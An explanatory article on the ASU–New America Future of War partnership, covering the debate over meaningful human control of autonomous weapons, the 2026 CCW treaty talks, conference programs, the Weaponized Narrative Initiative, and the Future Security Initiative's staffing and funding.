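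The political theorist Elke Schwarz made a more basic criticism in a 2018 article on the ICRC's blog, where she challenged the assumption that people can meaningfully control autonomous weapons at all. She accepted that agreement on the concept of meaningful control might help with legal accountability. But she doubted that people could keep enough agency to make moral decisions as militaries adopted AI, and she worried that diplomats would pass over this problem in order to agree on a legal definition.

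Roff and Moyes's own text partly supports this objection. They wrote that timely intervention might mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system could intervene. No person can act in picoseconds, so at that speed human control can only consist of limits people set beforehand, and the operator's part during the attack is close to the button-pressing that the paper rejects. The objection seems weaker for slower weapons in simple surroundings, where a commander can know what is in the area and call off the attack.

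### Use of the work and the Geneva talks

Roff presented her work to governments at an ICRC meeting in March 2016 and at the CCW meeting in April, and spoke at a British defense ministry forum on weapons reviews that October. The UN's disarmament research institute invited her to join its delegation to the Geneva talks in 2017 and again in 2018. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots offers Roff and Moyes's paper and a spreadsheet of the survey on its website. There is less evidence that the survey changed any government's position.

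The data describe the weapons of 2016 and have become more dated than the phrase "meaningful human control". The ICRC used the phrase again in November 2026, during the CCW's review conference, in a statement urging governments to act (ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026)).

Support for some kind of rules was broad by then. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in late October. Seven countries wanted a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee, proposed 2028 instead, with 15 days of negotiation in each of the two years.

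The CCW works by consensus, however, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report. On November 21 the governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). They did not settle what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), and any one of the 128 countries taking part could still block the result.

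## Conferences, weaponized narrative and the change to Future Security, 2015 to 2026

ASU and New America held the partnership's first annual conference in Washington on February 24 and 25, 2015, a year and a half before Heather Roff's survey came out. The first panel, "Machines That Kill: Will We Rely on Autonomous Weapons?", lasted 50 minutes, according to the program, New America and Arizona State University's *Future of War First Annual Conference* (2015). Peter Bergen moderated. P. W. Singer and Werner Dahm spoke, along with Ann Rondeau, a retired vice admiral, and Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who ran a laboratory on humans and automation. That afternoon Arati Prabhakar, the director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, spoke for 40 minutes about how technology would shape war.

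The next conference, on March 10, 2016, lasted one day. The heads of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps all spoke, but no session title in New America and Arizona State University's *Future of War 2016* (2016) mentions robots, autonomy or AI. The last panel, on where military innovation would come from, came closest to these subjects. Its speakers included the Air Force's vice chief of staff and Lynne Parker, who headed the National Science Foundation's division for information and intelligent systems. Roff was already working on the survey but was not on the agenda.

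By the partners' eleventh conference, on October 22, 2025, the only title that mentioned AI was that of a ten-minute talk on cybersecurity for AI systems (Future Security Initiative, 2025). A half-hour conversation on defense technology followed. The table compares the three programs, leaving out meals, breaks and opening remarks.

| Conference | Robots, autonomy or AI in the title | Military technology in general | All sessions |
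|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | 50 minutes | 40 minutes | 14 hours |
| March 2016 | None | 45 minutes | 8¼ hours |
| October 2025 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | About 6½ hours |

Technology took up about a tenth of the time at all three conferences, but only in 2015 did a session title mention autonomous weapons.

Titles are a rough measure, because speakers also brought up AI in sessions on other subjects. ASU News' *Predicting a new era of security* reports that they discussed it at length in 2025. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said AI could be one of the world's greatest sources of prosperity, "but we could also screw it up." Greg Simer, chief technology officer of the weapons maker Northrop Grumman, said military AI would work only if aircraft, spacecraft and submarines could pass data to one another. Singer argued that generative AI and drones were changing the "math" of war. Gina Bennett,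 a retired CIA analyst, worried that people would let AI think for them and then decide for them. Her warning comes closest to the debate about human control, but she was talking about people's ability to think. None of the remarks ASU News quoted concerned weapons that choose their own targets.

The organizers renamed the Future of War Conference the Future Security Forum in 2019. They wanted the name to reflect "an interdisciplinary engagement with security", according to the Future Security Initiative's *Future Security Forum* page. The conference had already covered broader subjects in 2015, when its second panel was about climate change and pandemics.

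Over the first eleven conferences, the organizers counted more than 4,000 in-person attendees, 30,000 livestream viewers and 300 speakers. They held the conference online from 2020 to 2022, so in-person attendance averaged about 500 at the other eight. The 2025 forum drew just over 350 people.

### The Weaponized Narrative Initiative

The Center's best-known project outside drones, the Weaponized Narrative Initiative, began with an essay. On January 3, 2017, Brad Allenby, an ASU professor of engineering and ethics, and Joel Garreau, an ASU law professor and former Washington Post reporter, published *Weaponized Narrative Is the New Battlespace* in Defense One. US intelligence agencies and Congress were then examining Russian interference in the 2016 election. Allenby and Garreau argued that stealth aircraft and special forces were no use against an adversary that could control an American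 election. They became co-directors of the new initiative.

In the essay they defined weaponized narrative as an attempt to undermine an opponent's "civilization, identity, and will" by creating confusion and division. Allenby narrowed the definition later that year in *The Age of Weaponized Narrative, or, Where Have You Gone, Walter Cronkite?*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He excluded advertising and the stories that governments tell their own people to stay in power, such as Soviet propaganda for Soviet citizens.

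In Allenby and Garreau's account, an attack exploits the fact that people and institutions can handle only so much information. When too much arrives too quickly, they fall back on simple stories about who they are and who threatens them. The attacker finds a group that already leans toward such a story and supplies news, true or false, that fits it. Anger and fear then draw the group together, and its members stop trusting outsiders, including the journalists and officials who might correct a false report.

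After that, the attacker can keep supplying falsehoods that the group is ready to believe. Spreading doubt about the target country's press, courts or security agencies is enough, even if the attacker has no convincing story of its own. If the attack works, the country becomes too divided to respond, and the attacker gets what it wants with little or no fighting.

Their main example was Russia's campaign against Ukraine. Russia described Ukraine as part of a greater Russia, and itself as the heir to an Orthodox empire. Allenby argued that these stories helped Russia invade Crimea and eastern Ukraine in 2014, and called this use tactical because it supported a particular operation. Russian interference in American and European elections was strategic, since it was meant to weaken the West over many years. The stories about Ukraine also strengthened Vladimir Putin's government at home, a purpose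 that Allenby's definition excludes, so they fit it only partly.

The evidence that such attacks work was thin. Russia also sent soldiers into Ukraine, so the invasion can't show how much the stories contributed. The Defense One essay added Brexit and the 2016 American election as examples, but described Russia's part in such campaigns as "known or suspected" and said it combined with local causes. Allenby treated a chant of "Russia is our friend!" by a small group of far-right protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia, as a measure of Russia's success. The chant shows that the protesters liked Russia, but not that Russia had persuaded them.

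He was more careful about Cambridge Analytica, which analyzed voter data for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether targeting voters with such data had decided the election, but said this did not matter because the technology would soon be able to manipulate individual voters. The disagreement about 2016 was a reason to doubt that forecast.

Allenby and Garreau recommended that the United States learn to recognize weaponized narrative, defend against it and "put it to our own uses." Allenby's later article was more specific about defense. In the short term, he wanted the country to assess its vulnerabilities and restore trust in good journalism. In the long term, he thought it needed a new national story that people could believe, which meant dealing with racial tension, intolerance of immigrants and the lack of economic mobility.

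The advice to use weaponized narrative is hard to reconcile with the rest of Allenby and Garreau's argument. They said it replaces rational understanding with emotional certainty, and Allenby wanted to protect institutions that depend on rational citizens. He and Garreau did not explain how a democracy could spread such stories abroad without damaging trust at home.

Weaponized narrative can look like ordinary propaganda, and Allenby told ASU News (2017) that the strategy itself was not new. But he argued that conditions had changed. People now received far more information, social media let them choose the facts that suited their group, and data on individuals let an attacker tailor a message to each person. Rivals that could not match the American military also had a strong reason to use such methods, which were cheap and unlikely to provoke an armed response.

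Allenby made a good case that propaganda has become faster and cheaper, but a less persuasive one that this is a separate kind of warfare, because most of the conditions he described would divide a society even without a foreign government's involvement. Calling the result a weapon may lead officials to look for an attacker when the main causes are domestic.

The Initiative had separate directorates for research and operations. Its website, partly copied in LittleSis, invited the public to submit examples of possible attacks and to help work out how to use narrative and defend against it. At the 2017 Future of War Conference, Allenby presented the project to an audience that included officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and the White House. The Center also published a collection of writing on the subject that year, according to the *White Paper on Weaponized Narrative*, which traces the term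 to the Defense One essay. Allenby and Garreau told C4ISRNET (2017), a military technology publication, that they believed the method's recent success would encourage more attacks.

It is less clear when Allenby and Garreau's Initiative ended than when it began. In 2023 Ajit Maan, a philosopher who wrote *Narrative Warfare*, started a Weaponized Narrative Project at the new Future Security Initiative. The project studies how adversaries use narrative against the United States and how the country can resist it. The Future Security Initiative's 2025 report calls Allenby and Garreau's work "a prior effort" and lists the two men only as affiliated faculty. That year Maan published five articles in Homeland Security Today, a trade publication, on subjects such as American preparedness.

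Robert Schmidle, a retired Marine general who was the first deputy commander of US Cyber Command, runs a related project on what he calls Chinese "cognitive warfare". He argues that China tries to change how people perceive information rather than the information itself, so technical defenses may not be enough. In December 2025 the FSI also hosted the Dartmouth political scientist Brendan Nyhan for a talk called "Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation", a title that suggests more caution about such threats.

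### When the Center became the FSI

"Future security" replaced "future of war" in stages. The conference changed its name in 2019, ASU's fellows at New America became Future Security Fellows with the class of 2020, and the Center changed its name last.

The Future Security Initiative's (FSI's) own reports disagree slightly about when it began. Its review of 2023 gives the middle of that year, while its *2024 Annual Report* gives the fall. The 2023 review also says that the FSI hosted that year's forum on September 13 and had applied for grants "in the six months since it was created". A summer launch fits these details best, and the later report may have meant the start of the academic year.

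In 2023 the FSI belonged to the School of Politics and Global Studies, as the Center had, but a year later it described itself as a hub for the whole university.

### Size and funding

In 2025 the Future Security Initiative had a team of 60: 32 faculty, 19 research fellows, five funded fellows at New America and four staff. It counted more than 140 other ASU faculty as affiliates. By November 2026 the team had grown to over 65, according to the initiative's staff page. Many of these people work part-time or live elsewhere, so the team is much smaller in practice than a department with 60 full-time employees.

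The FSI's largest teaching program is an online master's degree in global security, which had about 200 students in 2025. Around half were veterans or still in the military, and nearly all worked while studying. The degree predates the FSI by several years and has more than 500 graduates. The FSI has also started two smaller centers, one that prepares students for intelligence careers and one on agriculture and national security.

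The FSI also runs the Small Wars Journal, an online magazine about insurgencies and other conflicts, which it took over in 2024 and relaunched that November. The journal publishes about ten articles a week. The 2025 report lists over 3.8 million "visits" to the journal in one place and 3.8 million "visitors" in another. "Visits" seems more likely to be correct, since the report also lists 10,000 active users a week.

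FSI faculty and fellows led or managed more than $26 million in outside research in 2025. More than nine-tenths of that appears to come from one contract, a five-year, $24.1 million award that ASU won in 2024 to support the Irregular Warfare Center, a Defense Department body. Irregular warfare means fighting or weakening an opponent without a conventional battle, such as by backing rebels, spreading disinformation or applying economic pressure. Two smaller grants from 2024, for work on human rights in Iraq and on Iran's allied armed groups, were worth $1.9 million together. The three awards add up to $26 million, which is close to the 2025 total.

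The FSI also does not control all the money. The Global Security Initiative (GSI), the separate ASU unit that had employed Roff, administers the contract. Ken Gleiman, an FSI professor and retired Army colonel, directs the work, and researchers elsewhere at ASU and at partner institutions can apply for funds. FSI faculty and research fellows directed eight of the 19 projects the contract funded in 2025. Emerging technology is one of the contract's eight themes, along with others such as disinformation and the use of law as a weapon.

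### How much work on autonomy and AI remains

None of the 17 research projects described in the FSI's 2025 report is about autonomous weapons. One of the projects is the strike database, which mostly records attacks by aircraft with human operators. The 2025 proposal on armed groups' drones was part of more than $5.5 million in funding requests that also covered international development and ways to fight such groups. The report doesn't say whether any of the proposals succeeded.

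AI appears more often in the partnership's publications, but mainly as a problem for cybersecurity and politics. Of the 12 policy reports that the FSI and New America published in 2025, three name AI or AI-generated material in their titles:

- Seungmin (Helen) Lee wrote about protecting the data centers that AI depends on, and gave the ten-minute talk at that year's forum.
- Adriana Stephan wrote about fake sexual images of women in politics.
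- Ibrahim Waziri Jr. wrote about a standard format for documents on cybersecurity and AI governance.

All three came from #ShareTheMicInCyber, a fellowship that Singer leads for people from groups underrepresented in cybersecurity. A fourth report, on data centers in Africa, covers some of the same infrastructure. Singer and Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, wrote about deception in the war in Ukraine. None of the 12 titles mentions autonomous weapons.

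The work of ASU's fellows at New America has moved further from the original subject. The 2025 group included Seth Harp, who wrote about drug trafficking and murder around Fort Bragg, and Alex Palmer, who was working on a history of American intelligence in China. Molly O'Toole was writing about migration to the United States, and Vann Newkirk II gave a talk at ASU on the future of America's Black towns.

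The four fellows for 2026 are writing about the Korean War, Saudi Arabia, American immigration and the business of disaster recovery. These subjects fit the FSI's broad definition of security, which it bases on human well-being, but none of the fellows is writing about AI or weapons technology.

Some expertise on autonomy remains in the wider network. Jesse Kirkpatrick, an FSI research fellow who works on the ethics of new technologies, became co-director of George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center in 2025. His co-director is Cummings, who had spoken on the "Machines That Kill" panel ten years earlier. At ASU itself, Christopher Davis, who once operated the sensors on military drones, teaches for the FSI and writes about drone operations. Singer also runs a series on China's military that has covered its drone technology.

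### The forum in September 2026

The partners held their twelfth forum at New America's office on September 15, 2026, according to New America's *12th Annual Future Security Forum* (2026). Its subject was the lessons of America's wars in the 25 years since September 11, 2001. Security & Defence PLuS, a partnership between ASU and universities in London and Sydney, announced the topics in *Future Security Forum* (2026). They included counterterrorism, war reporting, how allies see the United States, and how the Iran war built on earlier policies, but not AI or autonomous weapons.

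The announced speakers included Joseph Votel, a retired general who had led US forces in the Middle East, and Louise Richardson, a terrorism scholar and former head of Oxford University. Bergen was also to speak, as the author of a new book, *All the Presidents' Wars*. The book is probably the history of the war on terror for which he and his New America colleague David Sterman received a $200,000 grant in 2023. They had planned to publish it around the anniversary.

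Gleiman, who also edits the Small Wars Journal, explained the forum's purpose in the journal's *SAVE THE DATE* (2026). He wrote that Americans under 25 know these wars as history, while the wars shaped the whole careers of many people over 40. He wanted to bring the two groups together.

The partnership remained active after the forum. In November 2026 Bergen and Daniel Rothenberg still directed it, and the FSI's staff page still described the fellowships as funded through ASU and New America. New America continued to count American strikes in Somalia into December.
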